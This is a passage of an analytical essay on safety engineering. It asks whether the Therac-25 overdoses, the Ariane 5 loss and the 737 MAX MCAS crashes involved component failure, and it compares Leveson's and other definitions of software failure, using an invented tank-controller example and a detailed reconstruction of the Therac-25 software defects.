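# Whether Therac-25, Ariane 5 and MCAS involved component failure, and what they teach about AI

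## The claim that no component failed

Safety engineering tries to stop machines, and the organisations that run them, from killing people or destroying things of value. For most of its history, engineers looked for the causes of accidents in broken parts. If a valve stuck or a wire snapped, they responded with sturdier parts and with spares that took over when the first one failed. In the standard methods of analysis, an analyst still lists how each component could fail, works out how the failures could combine, and estimates how likely each combination is. In this usage, a component is any part of a system with its own function, which includes computer programs, flight crews and maintenance shops as well as valves.

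Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor, thinks this picture leaves out a large class of accidents. She says a system can cause a disaster even when every component meets the requirements in its specification. People who repeat the claim often illustrate it with three famous cases: the Therac-25 radiation overdoses of the 1980s, the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. But each case involved an identifiable defect in an identifiable part. Either the cases are badly chosen, or "no component failed" means something narrower than it sounds.

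### Leveson's two types of accident

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that accidents can occur even when no component fails, contrary to what she considers a widespread assumption. She divides accidents into two types. A component failure accident results from one or more components failing, including cases where one failure sets off the next. Engineers usually treat such failures as random, since hardware wears out and breaks at rates they can estimate. A component interaction accident arises between components, which may be machines, programs, people or institutions, and it can happen without any of them failing. The error is then in the design of the whole system, and it is not random, because the same conditions will bring it out every time.

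In an earlier paper, *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, Leveson called the second type "system accidents" instead. She took the term from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who defined it differently.

The division depends on what "failure" means. For Leveson, a component fails when it does not, or cannot, perform its intended function, as set by its requirements. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, we would not say the brakes failed, because no one designed them to stop a car in that distance. By the same reasoning, a program that meets a dangerous requirement has not failed, however bad the result. Other engineers use the word more broadly. Leveson's definition also allows a broader reading, since it counts requirements that are "either specified or assumed", and an assumed requirement can be almost anything a sensible person would have expected of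 the part.

With failure defined this way, reliability and safety are different properties. Reliability is the probability that a thing meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking poison into the neighbourhood, and a component can always meet its requirements and still contribute to an accident.

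### The Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's first example is a NASA spacecraft, launched in January 1999 and lost on arrival at Mars. It was to land on three legs, which were folded for the journey and opened during the descent. Each leg had a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, because further thrust could tip the lander over. The designers therefore had the onboard software cut the engines as soon as the sensors signalled contact.

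The sensors also produced a brief false signal when the legs snapped open, high above the surface. Engineers knew about this and regarded it as normal, but the software requirements did not describe it, and the software designers made no allowance for it. The program therefore registered the false signal as a landing. When the program began using the sensor data at an altitude of 40 metres, it shut down the engines, and the lander fell and hit the ground at 22 metres per second, about 80 kilometres an hour.

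No individual part failed. The legs opened, the sensors gave the signal that sensors of that kind give, and the program responded to it as its requirements specified. More reliable sensors would not have helped, because even a working sensor produced the false signal. Testing the program against its requirements would not have helped either, because it would have passed. A requirement to ignore the sensors until the lander was close to the ground would have helped.

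The example supports the claim a little less clearly than the book suggests. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson presents the same story as only the most likely scenario, because the true cause of the loss is unknown. She also writes there that the flight software was "required to protect against a premature touchdown signal or a failed sensor". If the program is held to that general requirement, it did not meet it, and the loss was a component failure by Leveson's own definition. She could reply that the requirement never reached the software designers in a usable form, because nobody spelled out the false signal at leg deployment. That seems fair, but it means that the verdict "no failure" depends on which layer of requirements counts as the program's specification. On any reading, the hardware did its job, and the mistake was in what one group of engineers passed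 on to another.

Her second example, a batch chemical reactor in Britain, avoids the difficulty with the sensors. A computer controlled two valves, one for the catalyst and one for cooling water, and the process was safe only if the water valve opened first. Nobody told the software engineers this, and they apparently assumed the order didn't matter. Leveson concludes that "there were no component failures involved in this accident". Her slides, *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, give the missing requirement that the water valve must be fully open before the catalyst valve opens.

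The opening argument of *Engineering a Safer World* rests on these two cases and includes none of the three famous accidents. The Therac-25 comes up mainly in a much later chapter on design, and the book came out seven years before the first 737 MAX crash.

### The three accidents in brief

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which killed some patients and seriously injured others. The best-known defect is a race condition, a flaw that makes a program's result depend on which of two operations finishes first. If an operator corrected the treatment settings quickly enough, the machine could end up in the wrong configuration for the beam it fired.

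Ariane 5 is a European rocket that first flew on 4 June 1996, carrying satellites but no crew. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. Part of its guidance software came from the older Ariane 4. That software tried to convert a number to a format too small to hold it, the program did not handle the resulting error, and both of the computers that tracked the rocket's position and attitude shut down.

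MCAS, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, is software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave false readings. MCAS relied on that one sensor and repeatedly forced the nose down.

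### Who says it, and of which accident

Leveson herself makes the claim about Ariane 5, in a qualified form. Her spacecraft paper covers five losses, including Ariane 5, and she writes that no component failed "in most cases", because programs and equipment alike did what their specifications called for. She says that Ariane's main and backup computers shut themselves down "exactly as they were designed to do" when they encountered the same unexpected value. *The Ariane 5 Failure*, another analysis of the accident, agrees that the computer halted "as specified in other requirements".

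Both statements concern the shutdown, and neither shows that the program that attempted the conversion was free of fault. In the same paper, Leveson traces the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors in the software". Her "most" also allows for exceptions. The Mars Climate Orbiter, another of the five losses, was lost because a file gave thruster data in English units instead of metric ones. In another, an engineer entered a wrong constant into the flight software of a Titan rocket. Both cases are hard to describe as a part doing what its specification required.

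Practising safety engineers have made this claim about MCAS. In *Correctness by Construction*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Daniels (2020) wrote, "There is no evidence that the MCAS software failed to satisfy its requirements." He added that the requirements were unsafe. The engineers who wrote and assessed them seem to have considered a single activation of MCAS, but not the possibility that it could activate repeatedly until it drove the tail surface to its limit.

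Two years later Daniels and a co-author, Tudor, published the same point. They wrote that the software "implemented its requirements correctly", but that those requirements caused full nose-down trim "following an Angle of Attack sensor failure". Appicharla (2023), in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, quotes the passage to criticise it. Daniels and Tudor thus described a component failure in the same sentence in which they said the software met its requirements. The sensor failure did not affect their argument, which was for better requirements, but it matters a good deal to anyone who cites the crashes as accidents in which nothing failed.

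Appicharla raises a different objection, that Daniels and Tudor leave out human and organisational factors. The main omission, in his view, is what the psychologist James Reason called latent failures, which are poor decisions high up in an organisation that do no visible harm until something triggers them. If those count as failures, the 737 MAX crashes involved many, though none were in the code.

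Ashworth (2019), in *B737M MCAS*, a message to the same mailing list, comes closest to the sweeping version. He blamed the way engineers had put the whole system together, not "a failure within a specific component or discipline". He wrote in March 2019, the month of the second crash and before either final accident report, and was criticizing North American engineers' habit of concentrating on individual components. His statement reads more naturally as a judgment about where the important mistake lay than as a finding that every part worked.

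Others describe the same crashes as failures. Risktec, a safety consultancy, titled its article about them *The price of (single point) failure*. Gregory Travis, a pilot and software engineer interviewed in FierceElectronics' *Killer software 4 lessons from deadly 737 max crashes*, called MCAS "just unbelievably deficient" and put the deeper blame on Boeing's culture. Travis and Daniels can both be right, since software can meet its requirements and still be terribly engineered.

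The Therac-25 has the thinnest record of the three, and only a general claim covers it. In the automotive paper, Leveson writes that software-related accidents are "almost never" due to a failure of the software to satisfy its specification, and that almost all those of the previous two decades trace back to flawed requirements. The paper refers to work from 1998, so those two decades probably include the Therac-25. But "almost" leaves room for exceptions, and a race condition is an obvious candidate. In *Medical Devices*, her later retelling of the case, Leveson points out that there was no official investigation, so only partial information exists about how the manufacturer developed the software. Without the full requirements, it is also hard to show that the program met them.

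Leveson supports the generalisation mainly with her own reading of accident reports and a study by Robyn Lutz of 387 software errors found during testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft came mostly from gaps between the documented requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the craft. Lutz's study is useful evidence about where dangerous software errors begin, but it covers only errors that testers caught in two projects at one agency, so it does not show how to classify any particular accident.

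Even if the generalisation holds without exception, it is only about software. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of an F-18 fighter that crashed after a mechanical failure made data arrive faster than the software could handle. Leveson rightly lists it as a case of flawed requirements, but something in the aircraft had also broken. On Daniels and Tudor's account, the same is true of the 737 MAX. The claim that no component failed in any of the three accidents seems to come from confusing the claim that the software met its requirements with the claim that every part of the system did. Leveson makes the second claim about the lander and the reactor. About the three famous accidents, she and the engineers who argue along her lines mostly claim only that the software met its requirements, and they hardly claim even that about the Therac-25.

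Did a component fail in the Therac-25, Ariane 5 and 737 MAX accidents, and by whose definition? Do people who build AI systems learn anything from classifying these accidents as "no component failed" that they would miss by studying the defects directly?

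## What "failure" means when the part is software

Whether a component failed in these accidents depends partly on what happened and partly on what "failure" means. Engineers use several definitions, and the differences are easier to see in an invented case, where nobody disputes the facts.

A factory keeps water in a tank. A sensor measures the volume in litres, and a routine in the pump controller stores each reading as a signed 16-bit number, a format that can hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Another routine runs the pump until the stored number reaches a target. For years the tank holds at most 30,000 litres and the system works. Then the factory buys a 50,000-litre tank, sets the target at 45,000 and keeps the old controller. At 40,000 litres, the first of the sixteen binary digits is 1, which marks a negative number, so the controller reads the volume as −25,536. Because that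 is below the target, the pump keeps running and the tank overflows.

Nothing in the controller broke. Did the routine fail?

### Failure as a departure from requirements

Under Leveson's definition, whether the routine failed depends on its requirements. Suppose someone wrote them for the old tank, so the routine has to store any volume from 0 to 30,000 litres. It does that, so, like the brakes in her example, it has not failed. Whoever kept the old requirement for the new tank made the mistake.

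Now suppose the engineers updated the requirement to cover 0 to 50,000 litres, and the programmer used the signed 16-bit format anyway. This time the routine has failed, and the flood is a component failure accident, even though the program and the flood are the same in both cases. Whether a part has failed in this sense depends on its requirements, so an investigator can't establish failure by examining the part alone.

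Failure is harder to judge when a document asks for a routine "to store the volume of the tank" and gives no range. Leveson's definition covers such cases by including requirements that are "specified or assumed". If there are neither, she says, any behaviour is acceptable and there can be no failure. That is hard to dispute, but almost every real program comes with assumptions, and her definition leaves open whose assumptions count. The factory's owner assumed that the routine would work with the factory's tank, and by that assumption it failed. The programmer assumed that no tank would hold more than 30,000 litres, which was true at the time, and the routine did not fail by his assumption.

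Under a broad reading of "assumed", Leveson's own examples of accidents without component failure would involve failures. Everyone at NASA surely assumed that the Mars Polar Lander's software would not switch off the engines 40 metres above the ground. If that assumption counts as a requirement, the software failed. In practice, she seems to count only requirements that someone gave to the people who built the part. She therefore concludes that the chemical reactor's software did not fail, even though the plant's chemists presumably assumed that it would operate the valves in the right order.

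She prefers to blame incomplete requirements, and she borrows a demanding test of completeness from a colleague, Jaffe. Requirements are complete if they are enough to distinguish the program you want from every program you don't want. The requirement for 0 to 30,000 litres does not pass, because a routine that sounds an alarm at 40,000 litres and one that writes −25,536 both meet it. Leveson also lists unintended behaviour "beyond what is specified in the requirements" among the ways reliable and correct software can still be unsafe. Few specifications rule out everything bad that a program might do, so this category could include much of what programmers ordinarily call bugs.

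At least once, Leveson goes further than her definition allows. An appendix of *Engineering a Safer World* covers the Titan rocket that left a military satellite, which had cost about $800 million, in a useless orbit in 1999. Someone had entered a filter constant as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. The filter then reported the rocket's roll rate as zero or close to it, and the flight control software used that value to steer. Leveson writes that neither program failed, because both "operated correctly with respect to the instructions (including constants) and data provided". Here she measures the software against its own instructions, including the mistyped constant, and by that measure no program could fail. Measured against its requirements, the filter does seem to have failed. In the same appendix, she says it had to keep the rocket's upper stage from reacting to fuel sloshing in its tanks,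 and she lists this among the safety constraints that the flight violated.

Leveson's lecture slides *Software System Safety* (2004) had defined "failure" more narrowly, as "a basic abnormal occurrence", such as a burned-out bearing in a pump or a relay that does not close when it receives a voltage. If a relay closes at the wrong time because a part upstream malfunctioned, she calls that a fault, not a failure. The routine that runs the pump in the factory is like this relay, since it responded correctly to a wrong number. On the same slide she asked, "Does Software Fail?", and left the question open.

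### Failure as a missed purpose

Other computer scientists would say that the storing routine failed regardless of what the document required. In 2004, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to write down a minimum consensus among specialists who used the same words differently, an effort that went back to a joint committee of 1980. The paper distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

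In the factory, the fault is the choice of number format. It sat harmlessly in the controller for years, as what Avižienis and colleagues call a dormant fault, until a reading of 40,000 activated it. The error is the resulting −25,536 in the controller's memory, which becomes a failure of the storing routine only when the pump routine receives it. If another part of the program had overwritten the number first, there would have been an error but no failure. For the pump routine, the bad number is an external fault, and the chain repeats one level up until the tank overflows. A float switch that cut the pump's power at 48,000 litres would have kept the system as a whole from failing, even though the storing routine had failed.

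"Fault" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Leveson uses it on her slides for an event, such as a relay closing at the wrong moment, while Avižienis and colleagues use it for a cause that can stay dormant for years. "Defect" is a safer word for the second meaning, a flaw in a component or its design that may have no effect until certain conditions trigger it.

The larger disagreement is about what counts as correct service. Avižienis and colleagues judge a system by its function, which is what people intend it to do, and hold that the written specification may describe that function wrongly. A system can therefore fail either by departing from its specification or by following one that describes the function badly. They call flaws in the specification "specification faults", and their examples include unwarranted assumptions and typing mistakes. So the storing routine fails in all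 three versions of the story, and only the location of the fault changes. The fault is in the program when the document covers 0 to 50,000 litres, and in the document when it covers 0 to 30,000 or gives no range. By the same reasoning, the Mars Polar Lander's program failed, and the reactor's probably did too.

The short format would still be a fault if the programmer chose it on purpose to save memory, because Avižienis and colleagues class bad decisions made with good intentions as faults. They add that people often recognise such decisions as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

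They admit that judging by purpose makes failures "subjective and disputable". After an accident, it is easy to claim that a part was meant to prevent what happened, but hard to prove that anyone intended this beforehand. Leveson's test is easier to apply, provided the documents survive and are clear on the point. Under her test, a dangerous program has not failed if it did what a bad document specified. She accepts this because she wants engineers to examine the document.

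### Random and systematic failure

Industrial safety engineers classify failures by how they come about. Their main reference is IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, such as the equipment that shuts down a refinery. Under the standard, a random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because hardware has degraded. A systematic failure has a definite cause that engineers can remove only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documents, so replacing the part with an identical new one does not remove the cause.

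The factory would have a random failure if it kept the small tank and one memory cell wore out, so that the digit marking negative numbers stuck at 1. The sensor would report 20,000 litres, the controller would read −12,768, and the floor would get wet again. This time, a new memory chip would solve the problem. The chip's maker can test thousands of chips and estimate how many cells will wear out in a million hours. A second controller would probably help too, because its memory is unlikely to wear out in the same week.

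None of that works for the number format. A new chip stores 40,000 as −25,536 just as the old one did, and a second controller with the same program produces the same error at the same moment. Avižienis and colleagues conclude that identical duplicates protect against hardware that breaks independently, but that duplicates need separate designs to protect against a defect that the same conditions reliably trigger. If another team had built the second controller around 32-bit numbers, it would have stored 40,000 correctly, and the disagreement between the two controllers would have exposed the defect.

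Under IEC 61508, software can fail, but all its failures are systematic. The standard also counts mistakes in the safety requirements as causes of systematic failure, so its users agree with Avižienis and colleagues about the controller with the outdated document.

Hardware can fail randomly or systematically, but software can fail only systematically. Microprocessors, for example, leave the factory with design mistakes that their makers discover later and publish as "errata", as Avižienis and colleagues note, and every copy of the chip has the same mistakes.

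Engineers who forget this can choose the wrong protection. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes a culture in the Ariane programme of "only addressing random hardware failures". The rocket had a spare guidance computer that ran the same software as the main one. Such a spare protects well against a worn-out part, but the board traced the loss to "a systematic software design error".

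### The argument that software cannot fail

Some engineers think even "systematic failure" concedes too much. They say that software does not fail at all, and if they are right, nobody needs to look at the details of the three accidents to know that their software didn't. The plainest statement comes from a blog post, Entropic Thoughts' *Software Never Fails*. In outline the argument has three premises:

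1. Software is pure design.
2. Designs do not wear out.
3. Only things that wear out can fail.

Leveson supports the idea that software is pure design. She describes it as the design of a machine "abstracted from its physical realization". Engineers once had to build an autopilot out of mechanical or analogue parts. Now they write down the steps an autopilot should carry out, and a general-purpose computer that follows those steps becomes an autopilot. This removes the manufacturing stage, where defects such as a brittle batch of steel can arise, and leaves only copying, which is normally perfect.

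The philosophical version of the argument depends on the difference between a type and its tokens. The type is the design that all drills of one model share, and a token is one particular drill. In *On malfunctioning software* (2015), Floridi, Fresco and Primiero separated two ways for an artefact to go wrong. A token dysfunctions when it sometimes does not, or never can, do its job. It misfunctions when it may do its job but at least occasionally also has unintended and undesirable effects. A blunt drill dysfunctions, and a drill that makes good holes but overheats misfunctions. They argue that software, understood as a type, may misfunction in a limited sense but cannot dysfunction.

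The storing routine fits this scheme badly. When it turns 40,000 into −25,536, it does not do what it is supposed to do, which sounds like dysfunction. To keep the conclusion, one has to say that the routine's designers fell short, rather than the routine itself. The phrase "understood as a type" also leaves a lot out, because a particular copy on a particular controller flooded the factory.

Ten years later, *Can't Software Malfunction?* (de Haas and Houkes, 2025) gave two reasons to reject the view that every software problem results from either a hardware failure or a design error. First, software has become so complex that no technique reliably finds every fault, so its engineers do not have complete control. Second, many people and processes stand between the engineer and the running program, so a digital artefact's performance can vary, often for the worse, without a hardware failure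 or a design error.

Their point about control seems weak, because a programmer who could not have found a defect still put it there. The point about intermediaries is better. Suppose the factory replaces its controller, and the programmer wrote only "store the volume as an integer". The compiler, the program that translates this text for the machine, used 32 binary digits for each integer on the old controller and uses 16 on the new one. The hardware works correctly and the programmer's text has not changed. A defender can still say that the real design is the text and the compiler together, but then "design" has come to mean whatever ends up running on the machine.

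The premise that designs do not wear out is true of a program's text but less true of a running program. Avižienis and colleagues describe "software aging", in which a program that runs for a long time accumulates small errors until it slows down or stops. It may, for instance, keep claiming memory without releasing it, or let rounding errors build up. Restarting the program clears these errors. The defect that causes the aging was there from the beginning, so the argument still holds, but to an operator, a system that slows down over a month looks much like one that is wearing out.

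The remaining premise, that only things that wear out can fail, is false if taken literally. The blog post's writer counts it as a failure when a cosmic ray flips a digit in a healthy memory chip, though nothing has worn out. The writer actually uses a broader definition, in which a failure is an event that stops a component from doing what its designers wanted. A design error, by contrast, is present from the day the component leaves the factory. By the writer's definition, a relay that arrives dead from the supplier has not failed, because it never worked.

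The storing routine stored the volume correctly for years, until the factory changed tanks. By the same definition, that might seem to be a failure, but Entropic Thoughts calls it an "emergent feature", because the routine would always have turned large numbers into negative ones and the new tank only revealed this. The post examines ten well-known cases in this way, including the Therac-25, Ariane 5 and MCAS, and concludes that in all of them the software "performed exactly as designed".

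But "designed" has two meanings here. If it means what the designers intended, then nobody designed a routine to report that a tank holds a negative amount. If it means whatever the code makes the machine do, then every program performs as designed by definition, and no accident could show otherwise. The writer more or less grants this when discussing Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read the memory of web servers. The post says that nobody wanted the feature but that it was there all along.

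The writer mostly presents this as advice, and it may still be useful. Engineers who refuse to say that software failed have to ask which conditions set off the harmful behaviour, and they start looking for accidents in which every part works. The writer gives the same advice about people. "Human decision-making never fails", and a mistake is a sign that someone should redesign the system. This is consistent, but it means only bodies and hardware can fail, so the finding that no component failed in an accident with healthy hardware simply follows from the definition.

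In a much-quoted remark, the Ariane board described software as design worked out in great detail, which "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system". This supports the distinction between random and systematic failure, but not the claim that software cannot fail. In the next few paragraphs, the board itself speaks of software failing. It defines critical software as software whose failure puts the mission at risk, and it asks for a back-up policy that takes "software failures" into account. It also rejects the attitude that software is correct until someone shows it to be at fault, and recommends assuming it is faulty until the best available methods have demonstrated that it is correct.

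### A failure rate for a program that never changes

Researchers in software reliability accept that a program's text stays the same, and that the same input in the same circumstances gives the same result. They look for randomness instead in the inputs the program receives.

Suppose the factory's new tank also collects rain. It usually holds about 25,000 litres, but heavy rain pushes it above 32,767 on one day in a hundred. The storing routine goes wrong on those days, although its code never changes. If wet days come independently of one another, the chance of getting through *n* days without trouble is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 37 per cent for a hundred days and under 3 per cent for a year. Engineers use the same arithmetic for parts that break at random. Real wet days tend to cluster, so these figures would be rougher in practice, but an operator who knew nothing about number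 formats would see a controller that breaks down every few months for no apparent reason.

Avižienis and colleagues explain that a fault can lie dormant in software until an input activates it. They call most of the faults left in large and complex software "elusive", because activating them takes a complicated combination of the program's internal state and the requests reaching it, which occurs rarely and is hard to reproduce. From outside, such a fault looks much like a passing hardware glitch, so they group the two together as intermittent faults.

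A program can have a failure rate, but the rate depends on the program's surroundings as well as its code. The same routine never fails on the old tank and fails constantly on a tank that is always full. A good record in one setting is therefore weak evidence about another, and Ariane 5 flew with software that had a good record on Ariane 4.

Engineers also can't combine these rates the way they do for hardware. In fault tree analysis, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of two events that must both happen, and adds them if either is enough. *What is System Safety?*, a textbook chapter from the RVS research group in Bielefeld, explains that this arithmetic depends on the events being independent, and that too often they aren't. It also mentions analyses that found a failure unlikely to happen once in the lifetime of the universe, after which it happened regularly. If each of two controllers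 had a one-in-a-hundred chance of breaking on a given day, for unrelated reasons, both would break on one day in ten thousand. If the fault is instead in a storing routine that both controllers run, they go wrong together on one day in a hundred.

Entropic Thoughts makes this point with a database that can fail in four ways, at annual rates of 6, 1, 9 and 4 per cent, or 20 per cent in total. The last of these is the database program filling its own disk with log messages. Multiplying 20 per cent by 20 per cent gives a 4 per cent chance that the database and a spare both fail, but that is too low, because whatever made the first fill its disk may well affect the spare too. Instead of giving the log problem a rate, the writer would find out which conditions cause it and avoid them.

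When engineers know about a defect, avoiding the conditions that trigger it is plainly better than accepting a failure rate. For defects they haven't found yet, they don't know which conditions to avoid, and a failure rate based on realistic use may be the best information available. The two camps disagree less than the slogan "software never fails" makes it seem.

Leveson's deeper objection to relying on such rates is that they count only departures from requirements. If the factory's requirements document specifies 0 to 30,000 litres, the storing routine's failure rate is zero even if the floor floods often.

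### The three questions

There may be no single right meaning to choose. Fresco and Primiero, in *Miscomputation* (2013), argue that what philosophers of artefacts call malfunction is only one type of computing error, and they sort the types by the level of design or implementation at which things go wrong. For a real accident, it helps to leave the word "failure" aside at first and to ask three narrower questions:

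1. Did a physical part stop working as built?
2. Did any part depart from its written specification?
3. Did any part depart from what it was meant to do?

Every definition so far relies on one or more of these questions. People who say that software cannot fail look only at whether a physical part stopped working. Leveson looks at the specification, written or assumed, and Avižienis and colleagues look at what the part was meant to do. A systematic failure under IEC 61508 can occur when every physical part still works as built. The questions also separate the versions of the factory's accident. The last row adds a version in which the controller has no defect and the target is right, but a worker tops up the tank by hand while the pump is running, as the worker's instructions allow.

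| What happened in the factory | Physical part stopped working? | Departed from written specification? | Departed from what it was meant to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory cell wears out | Yes | Yes, the chip | Yes |
| Document covers 0 to 30,000 litres | No | No | Yes, the routine |
| Document covers 0 to 50,000 litres | No | Yes, the routine | Yes |
| Document gives no range | No | No, it sets no limit to depart from | Yes, if someone assumed the range |
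| Worker and pump fill the tank together | No | No | No |

Only the last row is an accident without failure under every definition, at least for the worker and the machines. For the rows in between, people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether anything failed.

The answers rest on different evidence. Investigators can often tell from wreckage and recorded data whether a physical part stopped working. To tell whether a part departed from its written specification, they need the specification, which they do not always get. What a part was meant to do is a matter of judgment, and an answer should name whose intention it relies on, because the factory's programmer may have meant to save memory while the owner meant to keep the water in the tank.

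## Therac-25 and the notion of a coding error

People disagree about the Therac-25 partly because, unlike with an invented tank controller, nobody knows everything that happened. Leveson and Turner pieced their account together from lawsuits, letters and the files of US and Canadian regulators, and they could not guarantee that the documents were correct. Their account explains three of the six overdoses fairly well, but the causes of the other three remain unknown.

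Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat tumours in two ways. In electron mode, magnets swept a thin beam of electrons over the treatment area to spread the dose to a safe level. In X-ray mode, which reaches deeper tissue, the electrons hit a target that produced X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much that this mode needed about 100 times as much electron current. A rotating turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. In its third position, the field-light position, a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would land. That position had no equipment to spread or measure a real beam.

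The machine was therefore safe only if the beam matched the position of the turntable. Manufacturers traditionally ensured this with electromechanical interlocks, devices that block the beam regardless of the computer's commands. AECL replaced many of them with software checks. A single programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the program for an older machine, the Therac-6.

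### Six overdoses

A single treatment usually delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of about 500 rads over the whole body kills half the people who receive it, although a small part of the body can survive more.

| Place and date | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome for the patient | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of a shoulder and arm | Unknown |
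| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | Unknown; AECL suspected a switch |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | No figure, but much lower than in 1987 | Chronic skin ulcer, surgery, minor disability | Unknown |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications five months later | Missed edit |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 when AECL recreated the fault | Brain injury; died three weeks later | Missed edit |
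| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April of complications, already terminally ill | One-byte counter |

The dose figures are rough. Clinics that recreated the Tyler fault measured very different doses because the software started the beam's pulses at different rates on different machines.

AECL's engineers did not believe the early reports. After the overdose in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it, and three days later they told him it could not. At Yakima, the woman's burn had a striped pattern, so the staff X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires didn't match the stripes. In February 1986 AECL wrote to the hospital that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar ones. The physicist at Tyler said the company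 told him much the same a month later. Leveson and Turner find this odd, because AECL had investigated the overdose at Hamilton the previous summer.

### The missed edit at Tyler

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at the East Texas Cancer Center was preparing a man for his ninth treatment, 180 rads of electrons to the upper back. She typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". Then she pressed the return key several times to accept the other values. The screen showed that the values were verified and the beam was ready.

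The Tyler operator started the beam, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". The display showed 6 units delivered of the 202 she had requested. The machine classed this as a "pause", which an operator could clear with one key, and she pressed it. Operators did this often. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days, and the Tyler operator had come away from training believing that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

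The patient had felt something like hot coffee on his back and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

Three weeks later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient and got the same message. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. They found that it depended on how quickly she edited the data. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that he had to type fast.

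Several tasks ran side by side in the program and passed information to one another through shared variables. From AECL's description of the code, Leveson and Turner reconstruct the sequence roughly as follows:

1. The keyboard task stored the operator's choice of mode and energy in a two-byte variable. Another task used one byte to position the turntable, and the data-entry routine used the other byte to choose the settings for the beam.
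2. Once the operator had entered a mode and energy, the data-entry routine loaded the beam settings and began to set the magnets that bend the beam. This took about eight seconds.
3. The routine set the magnets one after another, with a delay for each. During a delay, the program was supposed to look for edits, so that it could start again if the mode or energy had changed. But it looked only while a certain flag was on, and it switched that flag off at the end of the first delay. It missed any edit during the later ones.
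4. When the magnets were ready, the data-entry routine checked whether the operator had finished. The variable it consulted recorded only that the cursor had at some point reached the bottom of the screen, and not that it was still there. The routine moved on to the next phase and did not run again.

The turntable task did pick up the correction and moved the equipment for electrons into place, but the beam settings were still those for X-rays. The patient received an electron beam at the high current of X-ray mode, without the target and filter that should have been in its path. The ion chambers that measure the dose could not register so much radiation and reported a very low dose.

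This is a race condition, because the result depended on whether the operator or the magnets finished first. A tester who typed slowly and carefully would probably never have seen it.

### The counter at Yakima

The accident in January 1987 had a different cause. A man was due to receive 86 rads, including 7 from two small exposures to check his position on film. After those exposures, the operator turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the alignment and then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back. The console displayed "beam ready". The operator switched on the beam with the turntable still in the field-light position.

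While the operator prepared a treatment, the program repeatedly ran a set-up routine. A variable called Class3 indicated whether the turntable's position still needed checking. Zero meant that everything was consistent and the program could skip the check, and any other value meant that it had to do the check. The routine added 1 to Class3 on every pass to keep the value from being zero.

Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold the numbers 0 to 255. Each pass through the routine added 1 to it, and adding 1 to 255 returned it to 0. The program skipped the check whenever Class3 was 0, which happened on every 256th pass. The routine ran several hundred times in a typical set-up. On Leveson and Turner's account, the operator gave his command at one of these moments, and the software turned on the full 25-million-volt beam without a target or scanning.

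If operators routinely gave the command from the field-light position at random moments, about one command in 256 would coincide with a zero. That seems far too often for machines that clinics used every day, so the accident probably required another condition that the published account leaves out. The basic defect is still the same kind of mistake as in the factory, where a number became too large for its format.

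Leveson and Turner call this "a type of race condition" too. A New York University (NYU) course handout (2026) disputes the label. It condenses the program to a single thread, so that nothing runs in parallel, and the bug remains. The writer concludes that having two threads was not the problem. AECL's repair supports this, because the company made the routine assign a fixed nonzero value instead of adding 1 and did not need to change how the tasks took turns. NYU's lecture notes point out that Class3 only needed to record yes or no, and suggest that the programmer made it a counter because the computer had an instruction for adding 1 to a byte.

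### The suspected switch at Hamilton

In July 1985, the machine at Hamilton stopped five times during one treatment. It displayed "no dose" each time, and the operator told it to proceed after each of the first four stops. But the patient had received thousands of rads.

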